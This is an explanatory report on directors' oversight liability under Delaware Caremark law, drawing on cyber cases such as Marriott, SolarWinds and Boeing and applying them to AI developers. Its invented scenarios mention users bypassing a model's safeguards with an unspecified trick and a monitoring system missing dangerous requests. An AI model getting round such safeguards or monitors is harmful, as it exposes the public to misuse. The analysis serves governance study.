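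Few people with relevant careers are joining boards. According to Heidrick & Struggles' *2026 Board Monitor US* (2026), 6% of new Fortune 500 directors in 2025 had been a chief technology, information, data or AI officer. Companies filled 383 seats that year, so about 23 new directors had this background, and some of them may know little about AI.

Boards also change slowly, with an average tenure of 7.7 years. A director with that tenure at the end of 2025 had joined in early 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A director appointed then for expertise in machine learning would have had to relearn much of it while serving. Boards could look for people who still work in the field, but those people have less time. Heidrick & Struggles found that 83% of the working executives appointed in 2025 served on only one or two boards, while a third of the retired ones served on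 three or more.

Some of an expert's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. A person who left an AI team three years ago may be badly wrong about what current systems can do, but may still know how a test can give a reassuring result for the wrong reason, or how engineers describe problems they would rather not discuss. This matters more to a director than knowing what current systems can do, because a director's job is mainly to judge evidence that other people produce.

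Outside reviewers can supply current technical knowledge, and the expert director can help the board decide what the reviewers should test, read their findings and question management about them. For this to work, the reviewers should report directly to the board, and the board should replace them from time to time. Companies could also disclose when a director last did technical work, because an investor would learn more from "led a machine-learning team until 2019" than from a tick beside "AI" in a skills table.

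## When have directors been held liable for failing to oversee cyber risk?

No Delaware court appears to have held a director liable for failing to oversee cyber risk. Judges dismissed the suits over the breaches at Marriott and SolarWinds before trial, and a few other suits settled without a ruling on fault. Even a director who can't tell a good answer about cyber risk from a bad one is very unlikely to pay damages for overseeing it poorly.

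Even when the suits fail, the judges' opinions describe what directors heard and did in far more detail than a Form 10-K does, because shareholders who sue can obtain board minutes and presentations.

### What shareholders have to prove

The Caremark claim is named after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after federal charges over its payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct, and in 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies, approved a settlement. Judge William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

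The Delaware Supreme Court gave the doctrine its present form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a failed suit against the directors of a bank that had not reported suspicious transactions. Shareholders must show either that the directors completely failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or that they had one but consciously ignored the information it produced, usually by doing nothing about a serious warning, or "red flag". Both require bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

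For years, few such suits got far. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Contaminated ice cream killed three customers, and the company had to recall all its products and close its factories for months. According to Mondaq, shareholders alleged that managers had found increasingly serious food-safety problems beforehand, but that there was no record of the board ever discussing them. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) notes that the board also had no food-safety committee. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the failure concerned "mission critical" issues, and food safety is critical to a company that sells only ice cream.

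Suppose a hospital chain with ten directors loses its patients' records, and shareholders want to sue the board. The claim belongs to the company, so the directors would normally decide whether to bring it. To bring it themselves, the shareholders must show that at least five of the ten directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholders must state detailed facts that suggest bad faith before they can question anyone under oath. They generally have three years to sue.

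If they manage all this, the suit survives dismissal. That means only that the directors could be liable if the allegations are true.

### What Marriott's board knew

Hackers got into Starwood Hotels' guest reservation database in July 2014. Marriott bought Starwood for $13 billion in September 2016 and discovered the intrusion two years later. It first estimated that the breach had exposed the data of up to 500 million guests, and later lowered the estimate to fewer than 383 million.

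Will (2021) reviewed what Marriott's directors had known and dismissed the suit against them in *Firemen’s Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*. The board had ranked cybersecurity as Marriott's biggest risk for 2016, yet it ordered no specific review of Starwood's cybersecurity before Marriott bought the company. Five days after the companies signed the deal, Starwood disclosed that malware had infected payment systems at 54 of its hotels. A later internal Marriott report noted that Starwood lacked some standard protections for payment data. The board was not told about the malware or the missing protections before the purchase closed.

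Marriott's full board first heard about Starwood's security weaknesses in February 2017. The chief information officer told directors that Starwood had not required its hotels to follow the card industry's security standard, to encrypt card data throughout a payment, or to replace sensitive data with substitute codes. He said work on the codes would begin immediately and presented a plan based on four recommendations from PwC. The full board received its next cybersecurity update a year later. At that time, managers expected to finish moving Starwood's systems to Marriott's standards in September 2019.

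On September 7, 2018, Marriott received an alert about an unusual database query. Investigators found malware ten days later, and the chief executive informed the board the next day. On November 19, the company learned that files the hackers had handled contained customers' personal information. It announced the breach on November 30.

The shareholder's most promising complaint was probably that the board had bought Starwood without checking its security, but the judge did not rule on its merits because it was filed too late. The three-year limit expired by September 2019, and the shareholder sued that December, about ten weeks after the deadline. It had asked Marriott for records in January 2019, but the judge held that a request alone did not extend the deadline. Even a timely claim might have failed, because neglecting to check looks more like carelessness than disloyalty.

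The shareholder could not credibly allege that Marriott had no system of oversight, because the board and its audit committee had received regular reports and the company had hired outside assessors. So the shareholder mainly argued that the directors had ignored warnings about Starwood. Will rejected this for two reasons. First, the card industry's standard comes from contracts with card companies and is not law, and the shareholder had no specific facts showing that directors knew Marriott was breaking any law. Second, the directors hadn't ignored the problem, because managers had told them that repairs were under way. Will accepted that, in hindsight, the plan was "probably too slow", but a flawed effort is not the same as deliberately failing to act.

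A director with security experience might have asked in February 2017 which Starwood systems would stay exposed during the repairs, and requested progress reports before the following year. A yearly update to the full board seems infrequent for a known weakness related to one of the company's top two risks. But Delaware law did not make the directors liable for accepting management's assurances.

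Marriott itself fared worse than its directors. The UK's data protection regulator fined it £18.4 million, and a federal court allowed some customers to pursue claims that the company had notified them too late. Will held that neither the fine nor the ruling showed that the board had acted in bad faith. The D&O Diary's *Marriott Data Breach Related Securities and Derivative Suits Both Dismissed* (2021) reports that investors who claimed Marriott had misled them also lost in federal court.

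### What SolarWinds' board did not discuss

SolarWinds' board had done much less. The company went public in October 2018, 26 months before it discovered an attack on its software that affected up to 18,000 customers. Its shares lost almost 40% of their value. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) describes the board's oversight in those 26 months.

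Two committees of SolarWinds' board were responsible for cybersecurity. One, the nominating and governance committee, heard a briefing in February 2019. Executives stressed how serious the risk was and reported that the company had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018. The committee added cybersecurity to its charter that April. It seems to have planned another discussion for January 2020, but that discussion never took place. SolarWinds later produced minutes showing that the audit committee discussed cybersecurity in April 2020, but the judge, Sam Glasscock, found that the minutes would not change the outcome. The full board never discussed cybersecurity, and neither committee reported to it about the subject.

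Glasscock called this record "far from ideal" but found no sign of bad faith. Both committees were genuine, and one had discussed cybersecurity with management. Poor communication between the committees and the full board was not a complete failure of oversight, particularly over a short period that included the start of the pandemic.

The company had used the password "solarwinds123" since at least 2017, and an outsider emailed the IT team a warning about it in November 2019. The shareholders had no facts showing that any director heard of the warning, so they could not establish that the directors had ignored it in bad faith.

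This gives directors an incentive to avoid hearing warnings, because they cannot be liable for consciously ignoring a warning they never received. Many CISOs believe that their colleagues filter bad news before it reaches the board. The requirement to have a reporting system is supposed to stop boards from keeping themselves ignorant, but it is weak if one or two committee discussions in 26 months are enough to satisfy it.

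The shareholders appealed and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023) is a single paragraph that adopts Glasscock's reasons.

### Breaking the law or misjudging a risk

Both judges gave great weight to the fact that nobody had shown that the directors knowingly let their company break the law. Delaware gives directors wide discretion to take business risks, but that discretion doesn't extend to breaking the law. How much to spend on keeping criminals out is a business decision unless a law requires particular precautions.

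Suppose the hospital chain's board postpones a $5 million network upgrade so that it can open a clinic, and hackers then get in through the old network. A Caremark claim would almost certainly fail, because the board took a business risk that turned out badly. Suppose instead that the chain's lawyers had told the board that federal rules required the upgrade, and the directors decided that a fine would be cheaper. The shareholders would have a much stronger case, although the patients' losses would be the same.

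Courts draw this distinction because judges are poorly placed to decide afterwards whether a risk was worth taking, but can more easily tell whether a board knowingly broke a rule. One Delaware opinion described business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white".

It can be hard to tell whether a company's cybersecurity breaks the law. Marriott's lawyers pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have "reasonable" security. Two competent experts could disagree about whether Starwood's was reasonable, so a board could break such a rule without knowing it. More specific security laws would make it easier for shareholders to show that directors knew of a violation. Item 106 does little to help shareholders show this because it only requires disclosure.

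Glasscock also noted that in most successful Caremark claims the company itself broke the law, whereas Marriott and SolarWinds were victims of crimes. He was unsure whether a board's poor oversight is connected closely enough to a crime by outsiders for directors to be liable. He left that question open, along with whether directors can ever be liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk. He could imagine such liability in an extreme case, and he accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide online services.

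### Suits that survived dismissal

The successful claims outside cybersecurity had clearer rules and clearer warnings. Clovis Oncology's prospects depended on a promising cancer drug it was developing. Shareholders alleged that its directors ignored reports that the drug was unlikely to pass regulatory tests. The company lost $1 billion in value when the market found out, according to *Directors May Face Oversight Liability* (Reynolds, 2019). Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights the Significance of Director Oversight* adds that the directors allegedly failed to monitor whether the company followed its clinical trial protocols, and then let it mislead investors about the results.

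The suit against Boeing's directors followed two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the suit alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and ignored warnings between that crash and the second, in March 2019. In September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The ruling was not a finding of fault, and the directors stressed in a *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the judge had seen only a partial record.

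| Company and year of ruling | Main allegation about the board | Did the court see enough to infer bad faith? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell, 2019 | No effort to oversee food safety | Yes |
| Clovis, 2019 | Ignored reports about its main drug's trial | Yes |
| Boeing, 2021 | No safety oversight before one crash; ignored warnings before the next | Yes |
| Marriott, 2021 | Ignored weaknesses in Starwood's security | No |
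| SolarWinds, 2022 | No full-board discussion of cybersecurity in 26 months | No |
| Boeing, 2026 | Ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing | No |

The 2026 Boeing case concerned another safety failure after the board had improved its oversight. Under the settlement of the first suit, Boeing created a safety committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed safety at every meeting. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not replaced the bolts or recorded their removal.

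Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the shareholders' argument that a new failure after earlier misconduct and reforms should bring stiffer liability. In their complaint, the shareholders used 95 pages to describe reports to the board that they considered red flags.

Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13. Some of the reports concerned ordinary business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others were too vague. For example, the board knew that regulators had opened compliance actions, but the shareholders could not show it knew that any of those actions concerned records of removed parts. Still others, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft, had no demonstrated connection to the missing bolts. A red flag must be clear enough that ignoring it implies a conscious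 disregard of duty, and the problem it points to must resemble the harm that follows.

The resemblance requirement could be a serious obstacle in cyber cases. A board might ignore two years of warnings about employees' weak passwords, and the company might then be attacked through a supplier's software. The board would have been neglectful, but the warnings would have concerned a different weakness from the one the attackers used.

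Zurn seems generous to the board on one problem. Workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly, and according to the 2023 compliance report, efforts to fix this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn thought managers were still addressing the risk, because they had investigated the causes and added training. A sceptical director might have concluded that the remedy wasn't working. Still, whether to ask for a different one is a matter of judgment, and failing to ask would fall well short of bad faith.

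### Why settlements prove little

The best-known cyber settlement involved Yahoo, whose 2013 breach affected three billion accounts. In 2019 a California court approved a $29 million settlement of derivative claims against the company's former directors and officers, but no court decided whether the accusations were true. Shareholders had accused them of concealing breaches as well as failing to prevent them, so we can't tell how much of the payment reflected poor oversight.

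Defendants can have good reasons to settle even if they expect to win. Suppose directors face a 10% chance of losing $300 million, and a trial would cost $15 million. The expected cost of continuing is $45 million, so a $30 million settlement is cheaper. Insurance usually covers much of the payment, which makes settling easier. The shareholders' lawyers also have a reason to settle, because they may earn nothing if they lose at trial.

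A federal court dismissed the shareholders' derivative suit over Home Depot's 2014 data breach. While the shareholders were appealing, the company settled, agreeing to change its governance and pay their lawyers' fees. The settlement shows that Home Depot was willing to pay to end the case, but it is weak evidence that its directors had acted in bad faith.

Settlements can still change how a board works, regardless of who was at fault. The first Boeing settlement provided $237.5 million for the company and required the board to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, such as in aviation or engineering. It also separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

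### The UnitedHealth suit

A newer case arose from the attack on UnitedHealth's Change Healthcare business. On August 7, 2026, shareholders including Rhode Island's public employee retirement system filed an amended complaint in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that directors ignored governance and oversight risks for years, according to *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026). The complaint draws on former insiders' accounts of how the company handled cybersecurity after buying the business, and alleges that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit that had found problems in its Medicare billing. The shareholders also accuse the company of misleading investors, according to *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026).

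No court had tested these allegations as of mid-August, and UnitedHealth declined to comment on them. In a separate securities fraud suit led by California's public employee pension fund, the judge had not yet decided whether to dismiss the case.

If the case goes further, the Medicare allegations may matter more to the directors' liability than the cybersecurity allegations. Knowingly letting a company overbill the government would be lawbreaking, while being slow to secure a newly acquired business could be only bad judgment. But healthcare companies have legal duties to protect patients' data, so these shareholders may have a better chance than SolarWinds' shareholders did of connecting weak security to a violation of law.

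### What board records add to disclosures

SolarWinds told shareholders in several annual proxy statements that its governance committee monitored and assessed the effectiveness of its cybersecurity programs. Shareholders probably would not have guessed from this that there was only one briefing in 26 months. This came to light because Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Marriott gave shareholders about 3,000 pages under this law.

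Such records can show when directors first heard of a weakness, what managers promised to do about it, and how long the board waited before asking again. They show less clearly how hard directors pressed. The minutes of SolarWinds' cyber briefing record only that a "discussion ensued", without indicating how long it lasted or how tough the questions were. Judges also mostly see the records of companies that have suffered a disaster, so we can't infer from the cases how a typical board behaves.

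In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The law limits them mainly to a list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes and materials given to directors in connection with actions the directors took. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get other records, such as emails between managers, shareholders must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. Courts were previously more willing to order companies to produce such emails when the formal records were inadequate.

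The change would have made little difference in the Marriott case, where the shareholder had sought only board-level documents. It matters more when the formal records are thin or when managers kept bad news from the board. The list may also leave a gap in oversight cases, because if directors heard a cyber briefing and took no action, a company could argue that the slides aren't covered.

Shareholders can't easily fill such gaps with evidence from other lawsuits. In 2025 Zurn ruled in the second Boeing case that shareholders had to base their complaint on the records they had obtained by inspection, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025). Shareholders need evidence of what directors knew to get past dismissal, but they can't use discovery to collect it until their case has survived that stage.

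### Does the high bar make oversight a formality?

The SolarWinds case suggests that directors can protect themselves without learning much about the risk, since two working committees, a charter that mentions cybersecurity and a single briefing were enough to defeat the claim. Lawyers' advice can encourage this. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards create a record at the time showing that they engaged with the risks reported to them. The advice is sensible, but a good record is easier to produce than good oversight, and a court deciding whether to dismiss a case mostly sees the record.

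The argument for the high bar is that directors have to take risks and will sometimes be wrong. After a breach, the weakness the hackers used looks obvious, and the many others that nobody used are forgotten. A judge who knows about the breach could easily mistake a reasonable decision for neglect. Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarises the law as requiring a good-faith effort, not omniscience or infallibility. Delaware may also have a commercial reason to keep the standard. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been trying to attract Delaware's companies by arguing that Delaware isn't friendly enough to directors.

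A lower bar for liability could also leave boards less informed. If every report of a problem could later count as an ignored warning, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports and managers to write vaguer ones. Zurn worried about this in the second Boeing case, where the shareholders based their complaint on the detailed reporting that the first settlement had encouraged.

This argument is convincing for boards like Boeing's in 2024, which received a great deal of information and tried to act on it, but much less so for SolarWinds, whose full board heard almost nothing about a mission-critical risk. Courts could expect more from such a board without punishing anyone for reading reports. For example, they could infer bad faith more readily when a full board goes two years without hearing about a risk that could destroy the company. Some careless directors would then face suits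 meant for disloyal ones, which is a real drawback, but a board could avoid this by putting the subject on its agenda.

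## Could directors be liable for failing to oversee AI risk?

Directors could in principle be liable, but no Delaware court seems to have decided such a case. As of May, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, knew of no ruling on a Caremark claim about AI risk. As of June, Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, knew of no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December. Coleman and colleagues expect Delaware judges to apply the existing Caremark doctrine to AI unchanged. Shareholders would still have to show that directors acted in bad faith, either by setting up no system for learning about a central risk or by consciously ignoring warnings from an existing one.

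Oversight cases of any kind rarely reach the end of a trial. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 but settled on the second day. The first Caremark trial to be completed concerned Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream and ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony about how the company monitored warnings had surprised the court. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

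### The suit against Alphabet's board

On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a federal court in California. The defendants include the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen alleges that they let Google build its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*. Because the suit is derivative, any damages would go to Alphabet. Rosen also wants executives to return pay and the board to change how it oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

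Rosen relies mainly on other lawsuits to show that the directors had been warned. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists copyright suits against Google from July 2023, April 2024 and March 2026. It also lists a $100 million settlement of an earlier biometric case against Google and the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to resolve a copyright case.

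The directors would struggle to argue that they had never heard of any of this. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, which Delaware judges have traditionally not treated as a red flag, and a company of Alphabet's size faces many lawsuits. A 2025 ruling about Regions Bank took a broader view, according to Yim, Cohen and Weiden in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, accepted a former executive's complaint as a red flag and held that several weaker warnings could together amount to one. By that standard, a run of similar lawsuits might be enough. The directors could still reply that they took legal advice and believed the training was lawful. Its lawfulness is disputed, but directors who honestly believed their lawyers' advice would not have knowingly broken the law.

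No court has tested Rosen's allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by late November. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports that Apple's directors have faced a similar derivative suit since August. Both suits are about how a company obtained its training data, not whether its models are dangerous. Copyright claims have already led to court cases and bills, so they are much closer to ordinary legal compliance than to catastrophic AI risk.

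### Misleading investors is a different claim

Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk, which kept the price too high. That part of the suit is about what Alphabet told investors.

Investors can sue over misleading statements about AI without showing anything about the board. CVS Health investors, for example, allege that the company concealed how much of its profitability came from using AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York narrowed their suit but let the claims about "actionable half-truths" go ahead, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

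CVS could lose this case even if its directors had questioned managers closely about AI every month. To sue the directors for poor oversight, shareholders would need different evidence, such as minutes showing that the board dismissed a warning about AI or never discussed the subject.

Alphabet faces both kinds of suit. In October an investor accused the company of making the launch of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model seem on track despite "disappointing training results", according to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*.

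Success with one claim does little to help the other. In the second Boeing case, a federal court had already let investors sue over the company's statements about safety. Judge Morgan Zurn accepted that the federal court must have seen signs of wrongful intent, but did not infer from this that the directors had overseen safety in bad faith, as Yim and colleagues explain.

### Why AI safety laws matter

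Until recently, a developer that tested its models for dangerous capabilities did so mostly by choice. A board that cut back the tests to save money was taking a business risk rather than letting the company break the law, so a Delaware court was unlikely to hold its directors liable.

New AI safety statutes turn some business decisions into matters of legal compliance. A law that California passed in 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having outside evaluators test every major model before release. If the directors know that the company skipped the test to meet a launch date, they have let it break the law. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the fine was smaller than the cost of a delay.

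Shareholders' chances of holding directors liable depend heavily on how specific the promise is. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, shareholders would struggle to show that directors knew the company had broken the promise, just as they would with a rule requiring "reasonable" cybersecurity. A law like this therefore gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks, unless the law or a regulator demands detail.

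### Two invented boards

Consider two invented Delaware companies, Alder and Birch, each of which sells nothing but access to its AI models.

Alder's engineers test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Only the chief executive receives the results. No committee is responsible for safety, and directors hear about it only when an executive happens to mention it. The tests show that a new model gives real help with weapons, and Alder releases it anyway. A customer uses it in an attack that kills 40 people, and Alder pays $2 billion to settle the victims' claims.

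Alder's shareholders would argue that the board had no system for learning about the company's central risk. The directors could point to the engineers' tests, but the suit against Blue Bell's directors went ahead even though that company had a testing programme. Blue Bell also hired an outside laboratory, and its executives reported to the board on food safety from time to time, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Bonadurer reports that in September 2025 the Court of Chancery also let most of a claim go ahead against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, who had allegedly failed to set up and maintain systems for overseeing compliance with drug regulations.

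The directors' better defence is that a criminal outside the company caused the harm. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery, in a 2026 case about B. Riley Financial, explained that oversight duties focus on internal compliance, not on detecting misconduct by third parties. But the complaint of Alder's shareholders is that nobody told the board about Alder's own test results, so they would not have to argue that the board should have detected the attacker.

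If a law required Alder to assess and manage this danger, a court would probably let the claim proceed. Without such a law, the outcome is hard to predict, because Delaware courts have not settled whether directors can be liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk. A claim that the directors ignored a warning would fail in either case, because they never received one.

Birch's board has a safety committee that receives a quarterly report on dangerous capabilities. In March an outside evaluator writes to the committee that users can get around the new model's safeguards with a simple trick, and advises Birch to fix this before release. The directors read the letter and do nothing. Birch releases the model in April, and in September an attacker uses the same trick.

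Birch clearly had a reporting system, so the shareholders would have to show that its directors consciously ignored a red flag. The evaluator's letter is a strong candidate under the test Zurn applied to Boeing, because the directors saw it, and in it the evaluator asked for a specific step and described the weakness the attacker used. If the evaluator had written only that the safeguards "could be stronger", the claim would probably fail.

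The court would then ask why the directors did nothing. If managers had assured them that a repair would be ready before release, the case would look like Marriott's, and the judge would probably dismiss it. The case would probably survive if the directors never discussed the letter and Birch's published framework legally required the company to resolve such findings before release.

The directors would face the greatest risk of liability if their minutes showed that they knew about this legal duty but released the model because a rival was about to launch. Regions Bank's directors allegedly let an unlawful practice continue for a year and a half while they planned how to replace the revenue. McCormick thought this supported an inference of bad faith.

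Board minutes could also protect Birch's directors from liability. Coleman and colleagues give two invented examples. One records that an executive gave an update on AI and that "no action was taken", which they think would provide no protection. The other records that directors asked about a backlog in checking models, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up. If Birch's directors had done that in good faith, they probably wouldn't be liable even if the answers later turned out to be wrong.

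Birch's directors are exposed to this claim only because they read the letter. As in the SolarWinds case, the law gives directors a reason to avoid hearing warnings, and a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to commission fewer outside evaluations. The duty to have a reporting system counters that incentive, and developers will find it hard to argue that dangerous capabilities are a side issue. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Directors of a company that has published such a warning can hardly say they didn't think the subject needed their attention.

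### What a successful suit would not do

If Birch's shareholders sued and won, the directors would pay Birch, and the victims would have to bring their own cases against the company. The damages would cover only Birch's loss. If the attack did $50 billion of damage but Birch lost only $2 billion through settlements and lost business, the directors would owe at most about $2 billion.

A director with $20 million can lose no more than $20 million, whether the company loses $100 million or $100 billion, so the threat of damages stops growing once losses exceed the director's wealth. Most directors would lose less than that, because insurers usually fund settlements of oversight claims. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) treats Blue Bell as an exception.

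Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that company charters can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not from a Caremark claim. So a board that honestly tries to understand an AI risk but gets it badly wrong will normally owe nothing. Because specialists disagree about AI, honest misjudgment may well lead to disaster more often than bad faith does.

Liability also comes after the harm. If police had stopped the attacker in September, Birch might have lost very little, and its shareholders would have had almost nothing to recover, even though its directors would have acted no differently. This weakness is tolerable when harms are frequent and modest, because boards can learn from other companies' lawsuits, but it is much worse for a catastrophe that might happen only once.

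Voting the directors out may not be possible either. Alphabet's directors and officers together hold 54.3% of the votes, according to Rosen's complaint.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

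In practice this mostly gives directors more freedom to protect the public. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. The public benefit form is meant to avoid that situation. It would matter less for Birch's release date, because directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product if they think that will protect the business.

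The public benefit corporation form does not give the public a right to sue. Under the Delaware Code, a company's public benefit does not create a duty from its directors to outsiders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The standard is also lenient, because directors meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a sensible person could approve. If Birch were a public benefit corporation and its directors had carefully weighed the evaluator's letter before releasing the model, they would probably win such a suit.

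Alder's directors might do worse, because they could not have weighed test results they had never heard about. A charter that made responsible AI development the company's purpose would make that ignorance harder to defend. This is a guess, as the public benefit corporation is largely untested at companies of this size. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test when the public benefit "becomes costly".

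Others worry about giving directors too much freedom. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that warns of the "Ben & Jerry's risk", that people appointed to guard a mission will harm investors and also defeat the mission. The name refers to the ice cream brand whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission.

### Should the duty be stronger for AI?

In the SolarWinds case, Judge Sam Glasscock could imagine directors being liable for failing to monitor a business risk only in an extreme hypothetical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could present such a case, because some AI risks are so extreme that courts could plausibly expect heightened oversight from the board.

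*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act weakens the usual case for deferring to directors. The Act does not regulate boards directly, but it creates expectations that companies will assess risks in advance and keep traceable records. One reason for deference is that judges can't reliably reconstruct a decision years later, but that reason is weaker if the company had to document the risk at the time.

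In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera opposes making it easier to hold directors liable. Matera argues that AI systems will always make some errors and that directors should not have to guarantee the technology's performance. In Matera's view, punishing directors for every danger they failed to detect would replace the test of bad faith with one of negligence.

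Matera would instead have boards watch for signs that their monitoring is failing. Suppose Birch uses an AI system to flag dangerous requests, and the number of flags halves in the month after a new model comes out. Users may be sending fewer dangerous requests, or the system may be missing more of them. A director can ask which it is without understanding the system. Matera thinks a court might infer conscious disregard if the board learned that the system was missing dangerous requests and kept relying on it.

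That approach suits Birch, whose directors receive figures they can question, but it would do little about Alder, whose board never sees the figures. Courts could deal with Alder by holding that an AI developer has no real oversight system if its board never sees the results of the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, whether or not a statute requires those tests. Judges would only have to check whether the results reached the directors, not evaluate a model or second-guess a release date.

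## Can the board of an AI developer oversee a catastrophic or novel risk?

A court can check whether test results reached a developer's directors, but directors can receive results and still oversee badly. To oversee a catastrophic risk, a board has to get the relevant information, understand it, and have both a reason and the power to act on it. SolarWinds' full board never got the relevant information about cybersecurity. Marriott's board eventually did, and it had plenty of power to act, but it accepted a slow repair plan.

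No AI catastrophe has tested a developer's board, so the evidence comes from how the companies are set up and from a few attempts to restrain or check a developer.

### Who is above the chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Under the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation then owned only about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft did, so its control comes from special voting rights.

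The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI confirmed this power in commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had reviewed the restructuring. It also promised that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and can question OpenAI's engineers as a peer.

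Kolter observes the company's board but does not sit on it. The Foundation's other directors sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so most Foundation directors were supervising themselves. In November 2025 Kolter, citing confidentiality, would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, so outsiders don't know whether it uses that power.

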